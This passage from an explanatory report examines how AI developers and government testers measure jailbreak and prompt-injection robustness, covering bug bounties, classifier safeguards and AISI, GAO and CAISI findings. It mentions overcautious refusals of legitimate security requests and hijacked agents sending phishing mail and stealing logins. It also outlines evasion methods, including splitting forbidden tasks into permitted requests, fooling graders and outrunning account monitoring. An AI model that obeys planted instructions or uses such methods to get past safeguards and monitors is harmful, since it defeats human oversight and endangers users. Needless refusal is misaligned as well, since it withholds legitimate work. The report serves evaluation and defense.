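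The same paper cites researchers whose graders often mistook a safe behaviour peculiar to Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made that mistake with other models. Attacks that add nonsense text to a prompt may cause a similar problem, because they can make a model give rambling answers that graders mistake for compliance.

Prompt injection is often easier to grade than a jailbreak. If the planted instruction is to forward an email, a program can check whether the email was sent, but there is no equally simple way to check whether a jailbroken model's answer contains dangerous chemistry. Anthropic used an automated check of this kind in its browser test for prompt injection.

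### What the testers counted

If 20 testers each try ten times on each of ten tasks, and 40 of the 2,000 tries succeed, the success rate per try is 2%. But very different systems could produce 40 successes.

| What the testers count | One tester breaks every task with one technique | Every tester breaks the same easy task twice |
|---|---|---|
| Successful tries | 2% | 2% |
| Tasks that anyone broke | 100% | 10% |
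| Testers with at least one success | 5% | 100% |
| Universal jailbreaks | One | None |

If the tasks are steps towards a chemical weapon, the system in the middle column is far more dangerous, because the successful tester can share the technique. The system on the right has one weak spot that every tester finds, and the developer can probably fix it. If a developer publishes only the 2% figure, readers can't tell the two systems apart. The success rate per tester would mislead them, because it makes the more dangerous system look twenty times better.

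Labels do not always show which unit a developer used. For an earlier test of its browser extension, Anthropic describes a "Best-of-N" attacker with 100 attempts per environment, but the published rate is the percentage of attacks encountered that succeeded, not the chance of a break within 100 attempts. Anthropic reports its lowest rate, 1.4%, for Opus 4.5 with improved safeguards, compared with 8.0% for the model alone. If each attempt had an independent 1.4% chance of success, an attacker with 100 attempts would succeed at least once 76% of the time. Real attempts are correlated, so the true figure is probably lower, but it could still be many times 1.4%.

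The rate also covers only attacks the agent "encountered", so it excludes cases where the agent never opens the page with the planted instruction. That is sensible for measuring whether the agent obeys what it reads, but a user who wants to know the risk of ordinary browsing also needs to know how often the agent opens such pages.

Competition rules can also affect the rate. In a one-week bug bounty that Anthropic reports, 0.19% of attacks on Sonnet 5 succeeded, but each participant could submit only one successful attack per scenario and model. Someone who failed 99 times and then found an attack that always worked would add one success in 100 tries. Such a rate measures how hard it is to find a successful attack, but is a poor measure of how reliably the attack works afterwards, which matters to people who copy it.

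### When two rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that two success rates can be soundly compared if they estimate comparable quantities and each test measures its quantity accurately. Published comparisons often fail the first condition. One jailbreaking study reported an 89% success rate for its new method and 31% for an established automated attack. The new method collected 392 answers to each question and submitted the most promising one for grading, while the older attack collected only one. If each answer has only a 1% chance of being harmful, at least one of 392 will be harmful 98% of the time. We therefore can't tell from these two rates whether the new method is a better attack.

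Attack success rates are also hard to compare when they come from different sets of attacks. In Anthropic's July card, attackers had a 2.0% chance of hijacking Opus 5 within 15 tries on the newer Gray Swan benchmark. In the September card, the figure for the same model was 4.8%. Gray Swan had expanded the benchmark from 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios to 1,804 in 37, and the later test included the fallback to Opus 4.8. Fable 5.1's rate in September was 1.0%, almost four fifths lower than Opus 5's on the same attacks. Comparing it with Opus 5's July figure would make the reduction look like only half.

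Even a shared set of attacks can favour one model. Gray Swan collects its attacks from competitions in which people design them for particular models, and the targeted models tend to do worse on the benchmark than models the attackers never saw. Anthropic now leaves out the targeted models. Comparisons with other companies' models are still flawed because Gray Swan tests those models through their public services, with whatever safeguards the services have.

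A stronger attacker can reverse the ranking of two models. The older Gray Swan coding attacker succeeded on 2.68% of tries against Opus 5 and 9.26% against Fable 5.1. The newer attacker succeeded on 90.93% of tries against Opus 5 and 56.87% against Fable 5.1. Each ranking is correct for the attacker used, but a buyer should probably give more weight to the results from the stronger attacker, because attacks improve.

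Companies can report results on scales that run in opposite directions. VentureBeat contrasts Anthropic's attack success rates, where lower is better, with the robustness score in OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, where higher is better. OpenAI's score covered known attacks on connectors, which link the model to outside services. Subtracting that score from 100% would give what looks like an attack success rate, but it would still describe static attacks on one kind of product.

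A rate can also fail the accuracy condition because requests labelled harmful are actually harmless. Chouldechova and colleagues examined the study of 17 jailbreaks, whose 160 questions were meant to violate AI companies' rules. One was a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Among the ten questions about political activities, answering one would clearly have broken OpenAI's rules, seven were borderline and two were clearly fine. The study had nevertheless treated success rates above 80% on these ten questions as evidence that jailbreaks defeated OpenAI's policy. A model could improve its score on such a test by refusing harmless requests.

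### The price in refused requests

A robustness figure is incomplete without the rate at which the model wrongly refuses legitimate requests. Anthropic's June card for Sonnet 5 reports both for a test of its coding agent, which used 61 malicious requests and 61 legitimate but sensitive ones, such as testing a website for vulnerabilities. Sonnet 5 refused 92.37% of the malicious requests, up from 76.60% for its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6. It helped with 91.55% of the legitimate ones, down from 97.33%.

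Whether that was a good tradeoff depends on how common malicious requests are. If one in a thousand sensitive security requests is malicious, then out of 100,000 requests, Sonnet 5 would refuse about 16 more malicious ones than its predecessor and about 5,800 more legitimate ones, or some 370 legitimate refusals for each extra malicious one. That ratio might be acceptable if each malicious request could cause a disaster, but it seems high for ordinary nuisance software, especially since an attacker can rephrase and try again.

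The measured rate of failure to help with legitimate requests also depends on the version of the test. After Anthropic updated this evaluation, its September card listed Sonnet 5 as helping with 96.9% of these requests, so the apparent failure rate fell from over 8% to about 3% even though the model was the same. As with attack success rates, only figures from the same version of a test are comparable.

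On a broader set of harmless requests in seven languages, Sonnet 5 refused 0.59% through the developer platform and 1.54% in the chat app, up from 0.40% and 0.99% for Sonnet 4.6. Most of the increase came from questions about explosives, including some about safety procedures and regulation. These rates are low, but Anthropic measured them without the classifiers that run in the product, so they count only the model's own refusals and not any harmless requests the classifiers would block.

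Safeguards can also worsen the response to a harmless request without causing a refusal, since Fable 5.1's weaker fallback model may answer instead. paddo reports that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of work in a computer's command line, because cybersecurity safeguards acted on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. A refusal rate doesn't count these cases, so a developer whose system uses a fallback should also publish the share of harmless requests that it sends to the weaker model.

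## Developers' own red-teaming and bug bounties

Most published attack success rates for commercial models come from the companies that sell them. A developer usually starts by having its own staff and automated tools attack safeguards that are still changing. It then hires security firms to attack a near-final version and runs a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for the successful attacks they find. Finally, it decides which reports count, repairs what it can and summarises the results in a system card.

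At every step of a test, the developer makes choices that can make its model look more robust than it is. If participants must get the model to answer ten questions to win, one very hard question is enough to stop anyone from winning. A small prize attracts few professionals, and a short deadline rules out slow attacks. The developer can also withhold tools that real attackers have, or test a prototype and then release a different system. Anthropic's tests since 2025 include several of these choices, which outsiders know about mainly because Anthropic reported them.

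### The first Constitutional Classifiers bounty

Anthropic's current method began with a bounty on Constitutional Classifiers, its filters for requests and answers. Sharma and colleagues reported on the bounty in January 2025. They received 800 applications, invited 405 people and estimate that 183 actively participated. Participants tried to get a model protected by the classifiers to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A report could earn up to $15,000, depending on how many of the questions the jailbreak got the model to answer, and Anthropic paid $95,000 in total.

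To grade the answers, the researchers put the same questions to a version of the model without safety training and turned its answers into checklists. A participant's answer counted if it scored at least half as many points as that model's answer. Participants submitted 113 reports after an estimated 4,720 hours of work (range about 3,200 to 7,400). No report met the standard on all ten questions.

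Some of the rules favoured the attackers. Sharma and colleagues described the system's architecture to them and, for most of the programme, let them resubmit once after learning which answers had passed. But attackers had to get all ten questions answered to win, whereas the paper defines a universal jailbreak as one that works on the vast majority of questions. A report that answered nine would therefore have counted as a failure. Nine reports answered more than six questions with half the detail of the unguarded model's answers. When the graders required full detail, no report answered more than five, so the safeguards did withhold a great deal. The choice of questions also mattered, since more than 30 reports answered the easiest one and only four answered the hardest.

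In many of the best reports, participants succeeded more by fooling the grading checklist than by defeating the classifiers. Some asked milder versions of the questions, and others obtained very long answers that scored points because of their length. Less information therefore probably got past the classifiers than the scores suggest, but participants who focused on fooling the grader also tested the safeguards less rigorously.

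A bigger problem is that bounty participants attacked a prototype that refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, too much for a commercial product. A later system raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and computing by 23.7%, but Sharma and colleagues tested it only with automated attacks. The paper's summary gives the bounty result and the later system's figures within a few lines of each other, so a hurried reader could easily attribute both to the same system. The researchers also rebuilt the classifiers to cover the bounty's full range of weapons, with a refusal rate of about 1.74%. This version stopped a sample of the bounty's attacks better than the prototype had, but the test was static because participants had designed those attacks for the prototype.

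Sharma and colleagues also tried to estimate real-world risk from the bounty result. Their most successful participant got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions, so they assumed that an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step of a weapons project and gets only partial help otherwise. If a project has ten steps and needs full detail at every one, the attacker's chance of success is $0.6^{10}$, or about 0.6%. The researchers offer this calculation only as an illustration, and it depends heavily on the assumption that the steps are independent. An attacker who can get six steps from the AI model also only has to find the other four elsewhere.

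### The public demonstration and the 2026 system

In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to try to jailbreak a demonstration of its classifiers on eight questions. Four participants succeeded on all eight, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The questions had changed since the bounty, and the classifiers probably had too, so the two results are not strictly comparable. Still, the invited group's failure was a poor guide to what a larger group could do. The company then raised the top reward to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks of an unreleased system protecting Claude 3.7 Sonnet, as Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* describes.

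Cunningham and colleagues, who published the successor system in January 2026, had people attack four designs with eight target questions each.

| Design | Red-teaming effort | Universal jailbreaks found in the programme |
|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 695,000 queries | Four, after 27 hours on average |
| One classifier that reads the request and answer together | 226,000 queries | One, after 100 hours |
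| A cheap screen followed by a stronger classifier | 569,000 queries | None at similar detail to an unguarded model |
| The final system, which also reads the model's internal activity | More than 1,700 hours | None at comparable detail to an unguarded model |

The final system needs about a fortieth of the computing that the single-classifier design used, and it flagged only 0.05% of ordinary traffic. Its result is much more useful than the 2025 one because people attacked a system that would be practical for a company to deploy.

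However, the standard for a win may have changed between designs. The five universal jailbreaks in the table drew out answers to all eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. For the two newer designs, Cunningham and colleagues report that no jailbreak produced answers with "similar" or "comparable" detail, which sounds stricter. If it is, someone may have gotten answers to all eight questions with half the detail without affecting the reported result.

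The required level of detail matters because disguising a request often makes the model's answers worse. When Cunningham and colleagues tried two attacks of the kind that had got past the older design, Claude Opus 4's accuracy on hard science questions fell from 74% to 49% with one and to 32% with the other. Counting every forbidden answer as a success would exaggerate what such attacks give an attacker. But a developer that counts only full-detail answers can miss how close attackers are getting, since a better disguise might reduce accuracy less.

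Cunningham and colleagues also compare designs by the number of serious breaks per query, where a serious break gets answers to more than five of the eight questions. The single classifier's rate was about half that of the separate ones, but participants found only two serious breaks in the single classifier and 13 in the separate ones. If the designs were equally hard to break, chance would produce a difference at least this favourable to the single classifier about one time in four. The 100 hours in the table is also a single observation.

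### The Fable 5 tests

Anthropic tested its new cybersecurity safeguards for Fable 5 with hacking tasks, such as writing ransomware or exploiting a software flaw. It chose tasks that models like Opus 4.6 and 4.7 could usually complete, so that a failure would reflect the safeguards and not a lack of skill. In its June 2026 system card, Anthropic reports about 100,000 attempts in a public bounty run with Gray Swan, which it estimates took on the order of 1,000 hours. Participants found no universal jailbreak, but they found two jailbreaks that each worked on a single task. Both were on the simpler tasks that also have legitimate uses.

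Participants in the public bounty attacked Opus 4.8 rather than Fable 5. Opus 4.8 was protected by the same classifier and a similar probe, a small detector that reads the model's internal activity. Probes are specific to a model, so Anthropic had to train a separate one for Opus 4.8, and it may have been stronger or weaker than Fable's. The system card explains this substitution, but Anthropic's launch announcement does not mention it in the sentence about the 1,000 hours.

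A private bounty did use Fable 5, and none of its 2,000 submissions succeeded. The public bounty averaged 100 attempts an hour. At that rate, 2,000 submissions would represent only 20 hours of work, or 100 hours at a fifth of the rate. Anthropic acknowledges that the programme was brief and that its checks on participants limited their number. It is continuing the private test with hourly pay, partly to keep people engaged. That seems sensible, because a prize-only bounty on a very hard target pays most participants nothing.

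Anthropic also did not give bounty participants API access, which ruled out heavily automated attacks, or let them rewind a conversation to an earlier point after a block. Its internal attacker, a version of Opus 4.7 without safety training, could rewind and had up to 400 turns per task. It completed 5% of the tasks on Fable 5, compared with 57% on Opus 4.8 and 73% on Opus 4.7 with their usual safeguards. Anthropic attributes the 5% partly to some tasks being simple. The comparison is good evidence that Fable 5 was much harder to break than its predecessors, at least for this attacker. It also suggests that bounty participants might have found more breaks if they had been able to rewind.

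The contracted firms mostly tested the Opus 4.8 stand-in too:

- Trajectory Labs used it to exploit a vulnerability in the Firefox browser. The firm had developed its technique on an earlier version of the safeguards and needed five days to adapt it to the launch version. It also broke several simpler tasks, but spent about five more days on an automated method without finding a universal jailbreak.
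- 10a Labs spent about 20 hours trying to get ransomware out of the system with established techniques, and failed.
- ALICE found that the system blocked borderline requests inconsistently, but could not get it to complete any of the tasks.

An unnamed partner tested Fable 5's own safeguards and found that the model did not comply with any harmful single-turn requests, whether or not they used one of 30 public jailbreaks. This was a static test, so it is weaker evidence than Trajectory Labs' failure to find a universal jailbreak.

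SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public* describes the Firefox break as involving an earlier version of the safeguards. This understates the result's relevance, because the technique also worked on the stand-in after the firm adapted the technique.

### Fable 5.1 and 5.2

Anthropic reports in its September card that it has found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for Fable 5.1. This is a weaker claim than saying it has found no universal jailbreak. Anthropic's example of a critical jailbreak is universal, easy to find, easy to turn into an attack, and effective on a model that gives attackers a lot of help. A universal jailbreak that took an expert two months to find might not count as critical.

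Fable 5.1 also permits more than Fable 5 did. Any user may now ask it to look for vulnerabilities in source code, the kind of work behind the export-control dispute in June. The change is reasonable because defenders need this help. But a permitted request cannot count as a break, so a developer can improve its record by permitting more requests without strengthening its safeguards.

Trajectory Labs spent roughly 74 hours testing Fable 5.1 and sent it more than 6,500 requests. The testers found no universal jailbreak but reported 11 possible breaks across four tasks. In one of the 11, the model had only found and repaired a flaw, which the policy allows. In the other ten, the testers had split a forbidden task into requests that were each permitted. Six of those ten produced no working exploit, and the remaining four produced one only with a less capable model supplying the critical parts.

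Anthropic stresses that Fable 5.1 alone never produced a complete exploit, and expects that weaker models could do about as well without it. Anthropic could test this by giving the weaker model the same tasks and the same amount of human help, but none of Fable 5.1's output. If the weaker model succeeded, the four exploits would be no evidence against the safeguards, but if it failed, they would be significant evidence, because real attackers can combine as many models as they like.

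The other outside results for Fable 5.1 were better. 10a Labs ran over 6,700 prompts without getting anything an attacker could use as a weapon. Gray Swan used an automated attacker to ask the model 200 questions, half harmful and half dual-use, and got useful information on only two, both dual-use. The attacker also produced no working exploits in 24 scenarios with known vulnerabilities. In tests with Anthropic's internal attacker, Fable 5.1 was about as hard to break as Fable 5, but the company had changed the tasks and the grader since June, so the new results are not comparable with the earlier 5%.

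Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable 5.2's cybersecurity and biology safeguards as "strong", but this is not a test result. The Fable 5.1 tests are evidence about Fable 5.2 only to the extent that the safeguards stayed the same and work equally well on the new model.

### Bounties at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI used a similar design in its 2025 bounty for GPT-5. It offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that got the model to answer ten questions about biology and chemistry, and $10,000 to the first team that got all ten answered using several jailbreaks. The second prize is useful because a patient attacker can use different jailbreaks for different questions. But participants had to sign a non-disclosure agreement covering their prompts, the model's answers and any findings, so a lack of public reports from them isn't evidence that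 the safeguards held.

Google's reward programme for AI products, launched in October 2025, excludes jailbreaks. Google pays for reports of attacks such as prompt injections that make a product leak data or take harmful actions, but asks users to report forbidden content through ordinary feedback. It thinks one-off payments are a poor way to fix problems with what a model writes. An absence of valid reports under the programme would therefore not be evidence that a product resists jailbreaks.

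OpenAI also relies on automated attacks, including GPT-Red, but those results mostly concern prompt injection. These programmes cannot be used to rank the three companies' models by their resistance to jailbreaks, because the programmes differ in what they forbid, whom they admit and what they pay for.

### What 1,000 hours without a universal jailbreak supports

Suppose people like the public bounty's participants find universal jailbreaks at a constant rate per hour. By the 3/n rule, 1,000 hours without one suggests, with 95% confidence, that finding one takes more than about 333 hours on average. Five people working 40 hours a week would reach 333 hours in less than two weeks. This fits Anthropic's expectation that the classifiers should withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts.

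In another rough comparison, people found four universal jailbreaks in 695,000 queries against the older Constitutional Classifiers design with separate classifiers. At that rate, 100,000 attempts would have a more than 50% chance of producing none. The bounty alone is therefore weak evidence that Fable 5's safeguards were better. They may still have been, since the tasks were different and an attempt at a hacking task may involve several queries. The internal comparison with Opus 4.7 and 4.8 is stronger evidence of improvement.

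Total hours can also overstate how hard a system was tested if most participants worked only briefly. Active participants in the 2025 bounty averaged about 26 hours each, while the universal jailbreak of the single-classifier design took 100 hours. The Fable bounty's 100,000 attempts averaged 36 seconds each, which suggests that many were quick tries.

Real attackers may have much more to gain than bounty hunters. Excluding payments for surveys, the 2025 bounty paid about $20 per estimated hour of work, and many participants must have earned nothing. If a criminal group paid its people $100 an hour, 333 hours would cost about $33,000, a good investment if the jailbreak helped the group collect one $500,000 ransom. Anthropic expects attackers with such financial motives to try. Etay Maor of the security company Cato Networks told SC Media that the safeguards are "speed bumps rather than barricades",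 and doubted that they would stop attackers with time, resources and motivation.

Real attackers, unlike invited testers, also have to avoid Anthropic's account monitoring. If it catches them after 20 hours, they may be unable to finish a jailbreak that takes 333 hours, unless they can spread the work over many accounts or practise on a similar system. The 1,000 hours are therefore evidence that universal jailbreaks take a lot of time and effort for people with the bounty's tools. Judging whether the safeguards are strong enough also requires knowing how quickly the monitoring catches attackers, which the bounty does not measure because it permits every attempt.

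### Conflicts of interest and what testers may publish

In these programmes, the developer usually writes the tasks, chooses the testers, judges their successes and publishes the results. Firms that test under contract may also want to be hired again. Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing unwelcome findings about Fable 5, including the Firefox exploit and the UK AI Security Institute's progress towards a universal jailbreak, but readers cannot tell whether it published every test it commissioned. A company that hired ten firms and described only the six most favourable results could describe each one accurately and still give a false overall picture. This is harder to check when a tester is unnamed, because outsiders cannot ask about its methods or its ties to the company.

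Companies that sell jailbreak hunting have the opposite incentive, because reporting many jailbreaks advertises their services. One such company, 0DIN, runs its own bounty programme and published *One jailbreak made headlines we already had 11*. Its jailbreak count is hard to compare with Anthropic's results without knowing how much each jailbreak unlocked.

Non-disclosure terms can legitimately stop testers from publishing working jailbreaks, which would help attackers. But testers can keep a technique secret and still report how many people worked, for how long and whether anyone succeeded. A developer that can veto such reports, as OpenAI can for pre-release tests, can suppress a result because it looks bad rather than because publishing it would be dangerous, and outsiders would not know the reason.

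The best reply to these objections is that strong tests need access that only the developer can grant. Sharma and colleagues needed an unguarded model to judge how much detail the safeguards had removed. Anthropic's internal attacker could rewind hundreds of times without losing its account, and the private bounty's participants attacked Fable 5 before the public could use it. An outsider with an ordinary subscription has none of these advantages, so rejecting all developer-organised tests would mean relying on weaker attacks.

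A developer can give testers this access without keeping full control of the results. Before testing begins, it can publish the number of tasks, what counts as a successful attack, the deadline and the names of the firms it has hired. It can also let each firm publish its own summary, omitting the attack technique, after a set period for repairs. Readers could then check whether the standard for success had changed and whether any firm's results were missing.

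## What government testers have found

Government testers do not sell models, and developers sometimes give them better access than other outsiders. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has published figures on how long its experts need to jailbreak leading models. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, tests both American and Chinese models. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, has covertly attacked commercial chatbots.

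### Access that other outsiders lack

Government testers can often attack a model before the public can use it. In May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that allow this. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the centre had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased. If testers find a weakness, the developer can fix it before attackers have seen the model.

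Government testers can also examine new safeguards before they go live. When Anthropic announced Fable 5's return, CAISI had already tested the classifier that the company trained in response to the Amazon report. In the same announcement, Anthropic promised government testers early access to future models and their safeguards, and said that its technical staff would work with them. A tester with this kind of help can attack each layer separately and learn which one failed, whereas a customer usually sees only whether a request went through.

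Developers also frequently give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards. These versions show how much harm the safeguards have to prevent. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) measured how far several models could get in turning known flaws in Chrome's code engine into working exploits. With their classifiers and similar safeguards switched off, Claude Mythos Preview earned 57% of the available points, GPT-5.5 41% and Opus 4.8 38%. If the classifiers had been running, a low score could have meant either a weak model or a good classifier. Testers can also judge the answers a jailbreak produces by comparing them with an unprotected model's answers, as in Anthropic's bounties.

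Government testers may also know more about the harms they test for. CAISI's agreements support testing in classified settings, and specialists from across the government can take part. That should help with questions about weapons, because some of the knowledge needed to judge the answers is secret.

### Expert time as a measure

AISI measures the strength of safeguards partly by how long an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak. Its experts eventually broke every system they tested, so a pass-or-fail result would be of little use. Measuring time distinguishes a system that lasts ten minutes from one that lasts a week. Readers can also convert the time into a monetary cost or compare it with the speed of the developer's account monitoring.

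Measurements of how long it takes to find a jailbreak should use a fixed standard for what counts as one. When AISI compared providers, kinds of request and types of access, it counted a jailbreak only if the forbidden information it extracted was about as accurate as what a similarly capable model without safeguards would give. A lower standard would shorten the times, because jailbreaks that get vague or wrong answers are easier to find.

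Estimates of the time needed to find a jailbreak also have to include failed searches. Suppose three experts attack the same system. One succeeds after 5 hours, another succeeds after 12, and the last gives up after 40. Averaging only the successes gives 8.5 hours per jailbreak, but dividing all 57 hours by the two successes gives 28.5, which is a much better estimate if a jailbreak is about equally likely in any hour of work.

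The time needed to find a jailbreak depends heavily on the expert. Someone who broke the previous version last month may need an hour, while an equally skilled newcomer may need a week, and a technique posted online can reduce the time to minutes. An expert-time figure therefore needs a date and a description of what the expert already knew. It also doesn't measure how long it takes to copy a jailbreak once someone has found it.

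### Universal jailbreaks in every system

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, states that the institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system whose safeguards it tested. AISI had studied more than 30 leading models since November 2023, though not necessarily all of them for jailbreaks. The result is strong evidence that no developer then had safeguards that could keep out skilled attackers indefinitely, but the systems differed enormously in how long they took to jailbreak.

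AISI attacked two leading systems with requests about biological misuse. The time experts needed to jailbreak them rose from 10 minutes on the earlier system to more than 7 hours on the later one, roughly forty times as long. The earlier system only required finding and applying a publicly known weakness, while the later one required developing a new universal jailbreak. The two jailbreaks worked about equally well.

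Two search times are not much data, and luck can produce a large gap between them. Suppose an expert is equally likely to find a break in any hour of searching. If two systems were equally hard to break, the later one would still appear at least 42 times harder with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+42} \approx 2.3\%.$$

The later system was probably harder to break, but under the same assumption the 95% interval for the true ratio runs from just above 1 to about 1,600. Real search times may vary less than this model assumes, in which case the interval would be narrower. An old public technique was enough to break the earlier system but not the later one, which is also evidence of improvement.

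The fortyfold rise may not reflect the industry's rate of progress. The institute chose this pair from a larger set of tests, and it warns that progress can look rapid or very slight depending on the systems and requests tested. It also measured only how often the model complied, and did not check whether the answers were accurate or usable by a novice.

At $100 an hour, seven hours of an expert's time would cost about $700. AISI expects a novice to take far longer, so the later system's safeguards might stop a curious amateur but barely delay a well-funded group that can avoid the developer's monitoring.

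### Where safeguards are strong and weak

AISI found that developers guard against biological misuse much better than most other kinds. Experts could need far more time to jailbreak the same model for biological requests than for other malicious ones. One reason is that some companies build classifiers for a single kind of misuse, which don't block other kinds. Another is that some dangerous requests have few innocent uses, so a developer can block them without annoying many customers. Safeguards were also uneven within a single subject, and some systems answered certain malicious requests without any jailbreak.

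A developer that publishes only its biology result may be describing the area where its model is best protected. A hospital worried about ransomware or a police force worried about explosives needs results for those subjects.

The differences between companies were just as large. Some recent models gave way to basic jailbreaks that anyone could find, while others took specialists many hours to break. AISI points to how much each company invests in defences overall and which products it chooses to give the best ones. Two products from the same company may therefore need separate tests.

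Models with public weights did worst. Anyone can remove their safeguards, and the developer can't repair copies already on other people's computers. In AISI's comparisons, experts broke one such model very quickly, in about the same time as the less well-defended closed systems. Some early evidence suggests that leaving certain harmful material out of the training data can keep a model from learning dangerous skills while preserving harmless ones, but AISI thinks it is still unclear how well this works in practice. Removable safeguards can also be a problem for closed models, though a milder one, when a company lets customers retrain them or use them without some of the safeguards.

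### Capability and resistance

AISI found that models' scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, barely help to predict how well they withstand attack, although more capable models might be expected to recognise attacks more easily. It compared the scores with the models' resistance to attacks from a public competition on AI agents that the institute had backed. The $R^2$ was 0.097, which means that a straight line fitted to the data accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance.

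More capable models may still be moderately more robust, even though the link between capability and robustness is weak. Companies with similarly capable models spend very different amounts on safeguards, which could hide the effect of capability. To isolate that effect, a tester would have to give a weak and a strong model the same safeguards and then attack both.

A more capable model can make a system easier to break. AISI gives the example of a strong model that understands a disguised request when the weaker model monitoring it does not. Upgrading only the main model can therefore give attackers a way past the monitor.

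### After December 2025

In February 2026 AISI announced an automated attack that defeated the best-defended systems. Earlier figures for expert time may overstate the effort a well-equipped attacker needs now, because software can do some of the searching for attacks.

AISI broke every system it tested up to December 2025, but the newest systems may be harder to break than those in the trends report. By June 2026, AISI had made some progress towards a universal jailbreak of Fable 5, though Anthropic said at the end of that month that nobody had yet found a complete one.

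The institute's red team published six more posts between April and late November 2026, but these mainly cover misbehavior by the models themselves and the monitors companies use to catch it. None appears to offer a new comparison of expert times. Readers who want to compare today's products with those of 2025 have to rely mostly on developers' accounts.

### GAO's covert tests

In spring 2026 GAO tested what a malicious user could get from publicly available AI products. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released to the public on 18 November, covers ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, which GAO had identified as the four most used generative AI platforms as of April. After talking to experts, GAO chose two scenarios, a mass-casualty bombing and an attack on the electrical grid, and tried each on two platforms.

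All four platforms produced an attack plan in under 12 hours. GAO used research, surveillance and interviews with experts to check that the plans were feasible. This check was more demanding than asking another language model whether an answer looked harmful.

The safeguards reacted in every test by refusing requests, removing information or suspending accounts, but GAO's testers got past them with common bypassing techniques. The useful measure is whether the attacker reaches his goal, because a developer that counted every refusal or suspension as a success would have recorded several successes against an attacker who still finished his plan.

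GAO tested the products with their ordinary safeguards in place, including account suspension, which many laboratory tests leave out. The companies also could not choose the questions, prepare the system or decide what counted as a break. AISI's results make GAO's success less surprising, since AISI's experts had often found models much easier to jailbreak on subjects other than biology.

The evidence for any single product is thin. GAO ran only one scenario on each platform, so each success shows only that a break was possible. If all four attempts had the same chance of success, four successes would put that chance above about 47%, with 95% confidence. The results therefore show that success wasn't a rare accident across the group, but they don't show whether any platform is safer than another.

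GAO also labelled the platforms A to D instead of naming them beside their results. Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026) explains that GAO assigned both the letters and the scenarios at random. A buyer therefore can't use the results to choose between products. Even if the buyer knew the names, a difference between two platforms might come from the scenario, because GAO did not try both scenarios on the same platform. The tests probably predate Fable 5, which came out in June.

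The 12-hour limit is not comparable with AISI's 7 hours, because GAO timed how long it took to produce one complete plan, while AISI timed the search for a technique that would work on many requests. GAO notes that its times could vary with the topic and the user's experience.

The platforms' contribution is harder to judge. GAO acknowledges that the information wasn't new, but says the platforms combined it into viable plans within hours rather than the weeks or months it would otherwise have taken. Saving that much time could matter a lot to someone who might give up or make a mistake. To measure the time saved properly, a tester would have to give the same task to a second group working without AI.

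AISI ran a comparison of this kind for biology. Non-experts wrote laboratory instructions for recovering a virus, some with the help of leading AI models and some with only the internet. The odds of producing feasible instructions were 4.7 times as high in the AI group (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). For example, if 20% of the internet group had succeeded, this ratio would mean that about 54% of the AI group did. The study measured how useful the models were and didn't test their safeguards, but a similar control group would show how much an attacker gains by breaking a safeguard.

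According to Bot Mutiny, company officials generally replied to GAO that they would keep improving safety. A covert retest that used the same scenarios, and ran each one on every platform, would show whether safety had improved.

### CAISI's tests of Chinese models

CAISI names the products in its published safeguard tests, but the two reports described here focus on Chinese models and use American ones for comparison. The first, from September 2025, covers three models from DeepSeek. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that, with a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, while the American models complied with 8%. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow planted instructions. In simulations, hijacked agents sent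 phishing emails, ran malicious software and stole login details.

The jailbreak gap is too large to dismiss as noise, although a static test with a well-known attack may make the American models look more robust than they are. The hijacking figure is harder to use because it is only a ratio. An agent that is 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions might do so 12% of the time instead of 1%, or 60% instead of 5%, and a buyer would react very differently to those two cases.

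CAISI ran DeepSeek's models from their public weights. As TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* points out, the results therefore describe the base systems and not the service DeepSeek sells. That service might have extra safeguards. But CAISI's setup is realistic for a company that downloads a DeepSeek model and runs it as it is.

The political setting is a reason for some caution. A White House plan directs CAISI to publish evaluations of leading Chinese models, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick responded to the DeepSeek results by saying that "American AI dominates". An agency with that assignment could choose tests on which American models do well. But DeepSeek's weights are public, so researchers elsewhere can attack the same models and check whether they find a similar gap.

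CAISI's July 2026 report on GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, is more informative because it uses several kinds of attack.

| What CAISI tested | How it ran the test | Result for GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Known prompt injections | The best of 31 public attacks, with four malicious goals, hidden in emails, calendar events or documents | No attack succeeded |
| Adaptive prompt injections | An automated attacker improved its attacks over five runs, with one goal and one hiding place | More resistant than other open models, less than closed American ones |
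| Openly malicious hacking requests | 30 requests, with and without the best of 30 public jailbreaks | Refused most |
| Exploit development | Ten tasks for an agent, with up to 300 turns each | Never refused |
| Sensitive biology questions | Direct requests and public jailbreaks | Complied more often than American models, less often than other Chinese ones |

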